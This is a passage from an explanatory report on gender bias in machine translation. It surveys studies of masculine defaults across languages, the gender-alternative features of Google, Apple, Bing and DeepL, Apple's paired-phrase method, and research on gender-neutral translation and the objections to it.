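|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 70 | 0 | 7 | 23 |
| Google Translate | 73 | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| EuroLLM | 63 | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 3 | 70 | 3 |

With the possessive, three of the four systems produced masculine translations about as often in Dutch as in the other languages. Only GPT-4o usually kept the sentence neutral. In German and Spanish, "their" sometimes led DeepL and Google Translate to turn one firefighter into several (*los bomberos*).

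Hackenbuchner and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to label the translations, and measured its agreement with their own labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average kappa was 0.69 for Spanish but 0.14 for Dutch, because GPT-4o labelled most of the neutral Dutch nouns as male. A study relying on those labels would have reported a strong masculine bias in sentences that don't specify a gender.

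Finally, they asked for translations of the 30 simple sentences with "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender". EuroLLM's answers were mostly unusable. GPT-4o gave several translations of each sentence, and the table shows what they contained.

| Target language | Alternatives per sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Both forms in one translation | Neutral or inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
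| Greek | 2.4 | 47% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| German | 3.8 | 29% | 29% | 6% | 17% |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 43% | 39% | 3% | 8% |
| Dutch | 2.7 | 7% | 36% | 1% | 54% |

Hackenbuchner and colleagues conclude that a suitable prompt can reduce how often the model defaults to the masculine. The near-equal shares of masculine and feminine versions in Greek, German and Spanish are weak evidence for this, because any list with one of each is automatically balanced. The results do show that GPT-4o could produce the feminine forms, so a lack of vocabulary can't explain why it seldom used them by default. The options also depended heavily on the language. GPT-4o produced neutral wordings fairly often in German but hardly ever in Greek, and it used different strategies from one sentence to the next.

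### Translation from Basque and other languages

The masculine preference might come partly from English, for example if a model associates the word "doctor" with men. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* provides some evidence that English is not the only cause, since every system it tested also favoured the masculine when translating from Basque, which has no grammatical gender.

The Spanish and French results were very similar. According to the study's scores, the systems made housekeepers masculine about 85% of the time in Spanish and 90% in French, and the scores for tailors, receptionists, hairdressers and nurses were almost identical in the two languages. The researchers report that the systems' choices generally followed Basque employment less closely in French than in Spanish. But for the 14 systems tested in both languages, the average correlation was 0.29 in French and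 0.30 in Spanish, and five had a higher correlation in French.

Training on more Basque text changed which genders the models chose in both Spanish and French. Latxa is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that researchers adapted to Basque. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the correlation with Basque employment rose from 0.22 for Llama to 0.41 for Latxa in Spanish, and from 0.25 to 0.35 in French. The smaller models improved similarly. Since the adaptation focused on the source language, these gains suggest that the gender of a Spanish noun doesn't depend only on what the model learned from Spanish text. Better understanding of the Basque job titles could also explain part of the improvement.

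When translating into Basque, the systems have no gender to choose, so the researchers looked for differences in quality instead. They wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and had the systems translate both. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest was for Batua, a Basque translation service, which did slightly better with the masculine versions of the Spanish sentences.

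Translation into English also favors the masculine, but in pronouns rather than nouns. *Translate With Care* (2025) found that when Google Translate gave a biased translation, it used "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. One version of mBART, fine-tuned on the study's data, used neutral pronouns in 93% of such cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2.5%.

### Portuguese and the languages with little evidence

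For European Portuguese, Xu and Mendes also broke down their results for the second person mentioned in each sentence, whose gender the English doesn't reveal. In half of the 120 sentences, this person has a job that people associate with men, and in the other half, a job that people associate with women.

| System | Jobs associated with men: masculine | Jobs associated with women: feminine |
|---|---|---|
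| Google Translate | 60 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| DeepL | 59 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 53 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46 of 60 | 41 of 60 |

The asymmetry is the same as in French and Greek, with all four systems using the masculine for men's jobs more consistently than the feminine for women's jobs. Google Translate never used the feminine for a mechanic or lawyer whose gender was unstated.

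However, the pronoun in each sentence probably exaggerates the stereotyping. In the example about the mechanic, the clerk and the lottery, a system that takes "she" to be the clerk will make the clerk feminine, whatever it would do without the pronoun. All 120 sentences give the first person an anti-stereotypical gender, so the pronoun nearly always matches the stereotype of the other person's job. Sentences without gendered pronouns, like those in *GENDEROUS*, would give a better estimate for Portuguese.

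Oprea (2025), in *GENDER RESOLUTION IN GOOGLE TRANSLATE AND CHATGPT*, used 175 constructed sentences and also found a recurring masculine default across five target languages. The extent of this default varied with the language, but the study is purely descriptive, and Oprea does not claim that the results generalise.

Most of the evidence on ambiguous nouns comes from Romance and Germanic languages and Greek. Some also covers Slavic languages, mainly Russian and Ukrainian. The WinoMT studies include Arabic and Hebrew, but their sentences contain a cue that reveals the gender, and there is little evidence on how systems translate into these languages without a cue. Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi and Marathi, the Baltic languages, and African languages such as Amharic and Hausa are largely missing. Existing methods may not suit all of them. For example, a program that checked only the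 noun would find no gender in the Hindi sentences *ḍŏkṭar āyā* ("the doctor came", masculine) and *ḍŏkṭar āī* (feminine), because the borrowed word for "doctor" has one form and the verb shows the gender.

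## Giving both genders, or neither, in the translation

A translation service can avoid guessing a person's gender by showing gender alternatives and letting the user choose, or by returning a gender-neutral translation, which doesn't mark the person's gender. Companies have mostly built the first kind of feature, and most work on the second is still research.

### Google Translate's two designs

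Google Translate began showing translations for both genders in December 2018. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced the feature for single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for whole sentences translated from Turkish into English. For single words such as "surgeon", Google only had to add gender information to its dictionary. Sentences needed a new three-step procedure, which Johnson described a few days later.

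First, a classifier detected whether the Turkish sentence left the gender open. A list of neutral pronouns wasn't enough, because Turkish often omits the pronoun. For example, *Biliyor mu?* can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of sentences that people had labelled, and estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.

For an ambiguous sentence, the translation model then produced three translations: one with a feminine tag, one with a masculine tag and one with no tag. Finally, Google Translate checked that the tagged translations had the right genders and differed in nothing else. If one had "really" where the other had "actually", for example, it discarded both and showed the untagged translation.

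This last step was the least reliable. The model almost always produced the gender that the tag requested, but two translations generated separately often differed in some unrelated word, so the service failed to show alternatives for up to 40% of eligible sentences.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a second design that reverses the order. The system translates the sentence once and checks whether the translation has a gender that the source lacks. If so, a second model rewrites the translation, changing only the gender. The system again checks that the two versions differ only in gender.

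To train the rewriter, Google took English sentences and swapped their pronouns automatically. Some swaps have two possible results ("her" can become "him" or "his"), so Google used a language model to pick the more natural sentence. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time. When Google Translate showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

Google also measured how often each design gave people a gender that the source didn't support. Compared with a system that showed one translation, the first design did this 60% less often for Turkish, and the second 95% less often. For Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, the second design reduced such cases by at least 90%.

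All these reductions are for translation into English, where changing a few pronouns is usually enough to change the gender. At the same time, Google introduced alternatives for English-to-Spanish translation, but it used the older three-step approach for them and published no separate accuracy figures. A rewriter for Spanish would have to change articles, nouns and adjectives as well as pronouns.

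### Sentences with two people

Both designs produce at most two versions of a sentence, one with all masculine forms and one with all feminine forms. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) shows why two versions aren't enough with the sentence "The secretary was angry with the boss", which has four Spanish translations because the secretary and the boss can each be a man or a woman.

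| Secretary | Boss | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe |
| Man | Woman | El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa |
| Woman | Man | La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe |
| Woman | Woman | La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa |

A service that changes the gender of the whole sentence at once offers only the translations in the first and last rows. If the secretary is a woman and the boss is a man, both translations are wrong, and a user who doesn't know Spanish has no easy way to combine them. Two versions cover half of the possible gender combinations for two people, a quarter for three and an eighth for four.

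Sentences with a gender cue for only one person are another complication. Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) gives the example "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", in which the lawyer is a woman but the driver's gender is unspecified. Bing Translator uses a coreference model, which works out which words refer to the same person, to find the people whose gender is unspecified. It then rewrites its first translation in several ways, removes ungrammatical candidates, and uses the translation model to score the rest.

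### Apple's method: one translation with paired phrases

Garg and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained a model to write a single translation that contains both forms of every phrase that depends on an ambiguous person's gender:

$$\binom{\text{El secretario}}{\text{La secretaria}}\ \text{estaba}\ \binom{\text{enojado}}{\text{enojada}}\ \text{con}\ \binom{\text{el jefe}}{\text{la jefa}}$$

Choosing independently from the three pairs of masculine and feminine forms would give eight sentences, half of them ungrammatical, such as *El secretario estaba enojada con el jefe*. The model therefore links each pair to an English noun. The first two pairs belong to "secretary" and the third to "boss", so making the secretary a woman changes both *El secretario* and *enojado*. One output then gives all four correct versions, or 2ⁿ for *n* people.

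The model writes each pair as a sequence of ordinary tokens, with special markers before the masculine form, between the two forms and after the feminine form. The links come from attention weights. During training, one attention head learns to put most of its weight on the right English noun at the moment when the model writes the middle marker. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} - \frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P_{m_i, a_i}$$

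The first term is the usual translation loss. In the second term, *k* is the number of pairs, *m_i* is the position of the middle marker in pair *i*, and *a_i* is the English noun the pair belongs to. *P* is the attention weight that the chosen head gives that noun, and *λ* sets how much the links count relative to the translation. If the head gives "secretary" a weight of 0.9 for *enojado/enojada*, the pair adds 0.11 to the sum of negative logarithms, compared with 1.61 for a weight of 0.2.

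When the finished model translates a sentence, a program links each pair to the English word with the largest weight.

Ordinary parallel text has no such pairs, so the researchers had to create them. They built a set of about 50,000 sentence pairs for each of five languages, then used it to train tools that could add gendered pairs, linked to their English nouns, to any parallel text. One tool finds the people whose gender is ambiguous in the English sentence. A second turns the human translation into an all-masculine and an all-feminine version, changing only gendered words. The places where these versions differ become the pairs, and a third tool links each pair to its noun. All of this happens before the translation model is trained, so users don't have to wait for several models to run.

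The researchers tested the model on sentences with one to three people whose gender is ambiguous, and on sentences with a gender cue, where it should offer no alternatives. In the table, precision is the share of sentences given alternatives that needed them, and recall is the share of sentences needing alternatives that got them. The gender gap is the difference in BLEU score between the masculine and feminine versions. All other figures are percentages.

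| Target language | Precision | Recall | Gender gap, ordinary model | Gender gap, new model | Pairs matching the human ones | Correct links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.7 | 87.5 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 48.2 | 94.2 |
| Spanish | 94.3 | 92.0 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 62.4 | 92.5 |
| French | 87.3 | 86.7 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 59.0 | 92.5 |
| Portuguese | 92.2 | 94.4 | 12.5 | 1.1 | 59.5 | 94.2 |
| Russian | 80.7 | 77.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 37.6 | 91.0 |
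| Italian | 93.7 | 89.4 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 53.0 | 94.6 |

The model offered alternatives for most of the sentences that needed them, even in Italian, for which the researchers had no annotated training sentences. Adding pairs to all the parallel text made a large difference. A model that learned about pairs only from the 50,000 sentences had a recall of 77.3% in Spanish and 67.8% in French. On ordinary text, the new model's BLEU score was at most 0.7 points below that of a model without pairs.

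The low share of matching pairs probably exaggerates the errors, because a good translation can use different words from the human one. For example, *El doctor/La doctora* would not match *El médico/La médica*. When the tools added pairs to an existing human translation, so the wording was already set, at least 87% of the pairs matched in every language except Italian.

Wrong links may be more serious because they attach a word to the wrong person. In Spanish, 92.5% of the links were correct. If errors were independent, all three links in the sentence about the secretary would be correct about 79% of the time.

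### What translation services offer in late 2026

| Service | Languages announced | Text | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | English to French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish | Single words | A feminine and a masculine translation |
| Google Translate | English to Spanish; Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian to English | Short phrases and sentences | A feminine and a masculine translation |
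| Apple Translate | English to Spanish, French and Portuguese | No limit announced | A choice for each person |
| Bing Translator | English to Spanish, French and Italian | Words and sentences | A feminine and a masculine translation |
| DeepL Clarify | Between English and German | Whole texts | Questions about the intended meaning |

Google may now offer alternatives in more languages than the table shows. As of June 2026, its help page listed alternatives for single words in "several languages" and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, without naming the languages. Google orders the two versions alphabetically by label, so "feminine" comes first in English. It also warns users when it shows only one gender but others may be possible.

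Apple has offered a choice of grammatical gender in its Translate app since iOS 17. Apple says in *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* that the feature uses the method Garg and colleagues published. As of November 2026, the feature covered three target languages, half the number in the published tests.

Microsoft introduced the Bing feature in March 2023. As of October 2026, its announcement of the feature was the only post under "gender" on its translation blog, so the company doesn't seem to have announced more languages there.

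DeepL introduced Clarify in March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). The feature shows users questions about gender, idioms, dates and words with several meanings. DeepL's *Clarify* says users need no language expertise, because they can answer the questions without comparing two German sentences. As of May 2026, the feature still worked only between English and German, and only for paying subscribers.

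Microsoft also sells translation to software developers through Azure Translator. The developer instead sets the gender to female, male or neutral and gets one translation. According to Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026-06-06 (GA)* (2026), this setting became generally available in June 2026, but only for translation by large language models.

Fairslator, a small independent tool, adds questions to the output of any translation system. In *The past and future of Fairslator*, Měchura (2026) reports that the tool works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, but calls the current version only a proof of concept. The University of Vienna is supporting an open-source replacement, which will let translators accept or reject a prepared rewrite with one click. This could reduce the extra editing that feminine translations now require.

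Spanish is the best served of these target languages. None of the companies' announcements covers English into Greek, Russian, Ukrainian, Arabic or Hebrew, although studies have found strong masculine defaults in several of them. A user can ask a chatbot for every version, but the answers vary from one sentence to the next, as the test of GPT-4o in four languages showed.

### When nobody can choose

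Alternative translations work only if someone can choose between them. A person watching a film sees each subtitle for only a few seconds and can't stop to choose a gender for every word like "doctor". A professional subtitler can choose in advance, but fully automatic subtitles need a single version.

Long documents may require the user to make too many choices. A text that mentions 12 people of unstated gender has 4,096 possible combinations of masculine and feminine. With Apple's method, the user would need to make only 12 choices, provided that the software recognised the same person each time. With a tool that handles sentences separately, the user would have to choose a gender for the same lawyer in every sentence that mentioned them.

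In DeepL's *How we made Clarify*, the engineer Simon Lenz says that people translating a long text don't want to answer all the questions at the end, so Clarify groups them to avoid too much repetition. Clarify also has to produce its questions quickly. The first prototype took 20 seconds, and the finished version takes about two.

An automated pipeline, such as a website that translates thousands of customer reviews, needs one translation for each text, so nobody sees the alternatives. Garg and colleagues also had to reduce their output to one translation per text to measure its ordinary quality. They kept the form in each pair to which the model gave the higher probability, which brings back the model's original bias.

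Microsoft's documentation, *Translate (2025-10-01-preview)*, says that without Azure's gender setting, an ambiguous source should produce neutral wording, or a random gender if the language has no neutral term. In one example, the same English sentence about an available doctor is translated with *La médica* in Spanish and *Der Arzt* in German, so the doctor is a woman in one language and a man in the other. The setting can prevent this mismatch if the developer knows the right gender in advance.

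The setting can also create errors because it overrides the source. If a developer sets it to "male", the translation of a text about a woman will probably use masculine forms. The setting therefore suits a letter about one known person much better than a news report about several people.

Even a user with plenty of time may not know the person's gender. Someone translating a foreign news story about "a doctor" usually knows only what the story says. If it doesn't give the doctor's gender, offering two versions means that the user has to guess instead of the system. Offering two versions also gives no suitable option for a person who is neither a man nor a woman.

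### Wording that leaves the gender open

A gender-neutral translation avoids these problems because nobody has to choose a gender. Translators can produce one in several ways, and the table shows an example of each.

| Method | English | Translation | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective noun | the citizens | Spanish *la ciudadanía* | Means "the citizenry", so its feminine gender says nothing about the people |
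| Rewording with a neutral noun | the pensioners | German *die Menschen in Rente* | Means "the people in retirement" |
| Rewording without an adjective | fit | Spanish *en forma* | Means "in shape" and never changes |
| Adjective with one form | arrogant | Spanish *arrogante* | Avoids *altanero* and *altanera* |
| Paired forms | the translators | German *die Übersetzer und Übersetzerinnen* | Names both men and women |
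| New word ending | the translators | German *die Übersetzer\*innen* | The asterisk is meant to include people of any gender |

The last two examples come from poco.lit.'s *Of whale sharks and homemakers for gender sensitive translation* (2021), which uses the example of a group of 99 women and one man. The traditional masculine generic, *die Übersetzer*, is also an accepted translation for this group. Paired forms let the translator avoid choosing between men and women, but they are not strictly neutral because they mention only those two genders.

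Groups are usually easier to describe neutrally than individuals. To avoid specifying the doctor's gender, "The doctor arrived tired" could be translated into Spanish as *La persona que ejerce la medicina llegó con cansancio*, literally "The person who practises medicine arrived with tiredness". This is grammatical, but hardly anyone would write it.

One sentence may also need several changes. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) marked every gendered word that would need neutral wording in 1,500 sentences for each of four languages. They found an average of about 2.5 such words per sentence in Greek and 2.9 in Spanish.

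### Whether systems turn neutral when the source is ambiguous

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, 2025) tested whether systems use neutral wording more often when the English doesn't reveal a person's gender. They examined translations into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic by 21 systems, including commercial services and large language models. They focused on adjectives, which should be easy to translate neutrally because most have a neutral synonym in these languages.

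The sentences came in pairs. In one version, a woman or man says "I think I'm talented", so the gender is known. In the other, "I" says it, and the gender is open. The researchers calculated the neutral response as

$$\Delta N = N_{\text{ambiguous}} - N_{\text{known}}$$

where each *N* is the share of adjectives that the system translated without showing a gender. A system that notices the ambiguity and avoids choosing should have a clearly positive score.

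With "I" and "you", no system gave noticeably more neutral translations when the gender was ambiguous. Every score was within 3 percentage points of zero. Most systems used more masculine forms instead. Even when the gender was known, an average of 39% of translations were neutral in Spanish and 19% in Czech and Icelandic, but only because the systems happened to use adjectives whose form doesn't change with gender.

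Dawkins and colleagues also tried singular "they", which English writers use to avoid "he" and "she". Five combinations of system and language then showed a neutral response, none of them in Spanish.

| System | Target language | Neutral, gender known | Neutral, "they" | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | Icelandic | 22% | 40% | Alternative endings |
| Aya23 | Icelandic | 30% | 38% | Neuter adjectives and rewording |
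| CUNI-GA | Czech | 20% | 28% | Adjectives with one form |
| ONLINE-W | Czech | 19% | 26% | Adjectives with one form |
| Unbabel-Tower | Czech | 19% | 26% | Adjectives with one form |

Claude had the largest increase. It came from writing endings such as *(ur)* after an adjective to show both the masculine and the feminine, which is closer to giving both genders than to giving neither.

The systems seem to choose an adjective first and its gender afterwards. When the speaker said something "demurely" or in another way associated with women, ONLINE-W's feminine translations in Spanish rose from 16% to 36%, while its neutral ones stayed at 36%. Neutral translation would require the opposite order, with the lack of a specified gender influencing the choice of word.

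Savoldi and colleagues tested models that, unlike these systems, were instructed to be neutral. Their test set, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Half of the sentences leave the gender open and should be translated neutrally, while the rest contain a cue that reveals the gender, which the translation should show.

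The study tested five open models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Phi 4 (14 billion). Each model had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it. The prompt contained four worked examples, and some versions added detailed advice on neutral wording. GPT-4o judged whether the translations were neutral and agreed with human labels in 92% of 1,000 test cases.

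The models labelled most sentences correctly. The lowest result, for Phi 4 on ambiguous sentences translated into Greek, was a little under 75%. They also translated nearly all the gendered sentences with the right gender. But after labelling a sentence "neutral", they often wrote a gendered translation, and in many cases the label and the translation agreed less often than they would by chance.

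Qwen was the best model overall, and Italian and Greek were the hardest languages. The advice on neutral wording helped, especially for the larger models. With neither that advice nor the general instruction to act as a specialist in neutral language, Llama 3.3 did no better than the small models.

The researchers then estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's output. The label "neutral" contributed about the same amount whether the translation was gendered or neutral. In the earlier WinoMT experiment, by contrast, identifying the person's gender before translating improved accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that a model that has identified a woman needs only the feminine form of a familiar noun, whereas a neutral translation may need a different sentence.

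Both studies used systems from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. Dawkins and colleagues tried 2025 versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Both used the masculine when simply asked to translate, gave masculine and feminine versions when told to consider gender, and used neutral wording only after a reminder that gender isn't binary. If the newer models behave the same way, users would still have to ask for neutral wording.

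### Objections to neutral wording

The most common objection is that neutral wording sounds awkward. This is fair for many sentences about one person, such as the Spanish example about the doctor, but less so when a common word like *arrogante* is already neutral. Savoldi and colleagues hired professional translators to write neutral versions of every mGeNTE sentence in Spanish, German and Greek, so neutral translation of formal text is at least possible. There is rarely one obvious solution, though, and three translators working on the same sentences produced identical neutral wording only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language.

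A stronger objection is that rewording can change the meaning. In one mGeNTE sentence, pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law. The neutral Spanish version begins *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, "There are pensioners who are in favour", which is a much weaker claim. ChatGPT suggested *fuerte* ("strong") as a neutral word for "muscular", but strong people aren't always muscular. Dawkins and colleagues accept that forcing neutrality can make a translation less faithful and less coherent.

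Supporters can reply that *el médico* also changes the meaning, by adding a gender that the English doesn't contain. Which change is worse depends on the text. In a job advertisement, an unnecessary masculine may discourage women from applying, and a slightly longer phrase does little harm. In a medical instruction or a report of a vote, changing "pensioners" to "some pensioners" would be a worse mistake than using a masculine plural.

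People also disagree about which neutral forms are acceptable. New endings and pronouns are especially controversial, and the instructions for mGeNTE told the models to avoid both new endings and paired forms. Dutch, for instance, has no settled equivalent of singular "they", and some speakers use *die* while others use *hen*. In *Dutch audience perceptions of human and machine-translated pronouns for non-binary referent in subtitles* (2026), Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem describe an earlier experiment in which readers understood texts equally well with either pronoun. But they found *hen* more awkward as the subject of a sentence and liked the text less, unless they knew that the person was non-binary.

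Daems and colleagues studied subtitles for *Sex Education*, a Netflix series with a non-binary character called Cal. Netflix's human translators translated 81% of the English non-binary pronouns with Dutch non-binary pronouns and avoided a distinctive pronoun for the rest. A machine translation system translated all 19 uses of "they" as a subject with a plural pronoun, as if Cal were several people. The 77 viewers who completed a survey considered the machine's pronouns the least suitable.

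Cal's case also raises an objection to neutral wording, which can hide the fact that a character is non-binary, while a new pronoun makes it visible. Savoldi and colleagues reply that they don't intend neutral wording to replace such forms. It is most useful when the gender is unknown or irrelevant, whereas Cal's is known and relevant.

### Comparing the two remedies

Offering both feminine and masculine translations is most useful to people who know the gender of the person described. A woman translating her own biography into Italian could choose the feminine once and avoid most of the corrections that a masculine default now requires. A neutral translation would spare her the choice, but it would also leave out her gender, which she may want to include. A leaflet that tells patients to consult a doctor refers to no particular doctor, so neither gendered form is right and neutral wording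 fits better.

Users who don't know the target language can still choose a gender if the system offers labelled versions or asks them a question in English, but they can't easily check whether a neutral translation has changed the meaning. Readers of a neutral translation have to accept wording that may be longer or less familiar, although they had no part in choosing it.

When a service fails to detect that a person's gender is ambiguous, the user sees one translation, usually with no sign that another was possible. The result looks much the same when a model fails to find neutral wording. Both failures generally produce a masculine noun, or a feminine one for "nurse", so the model's existing gender bias still matters in any system that offers these remedies.

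An unnecessary neutral translation is harder to notice than other failures, because "the member of the Commission" is good wording even for a commissioner referred to as "he" in the English. Only a comparison with the source shows that the gender has been lost. If a service offers a masculine version of a sentence about a woman, the user can ignore it. If it links *enojada* to the boss instead of the secretary, changing the boss's gender makes the secretary's adjective wrong, and anyone who reads Spanish will see the mistake.
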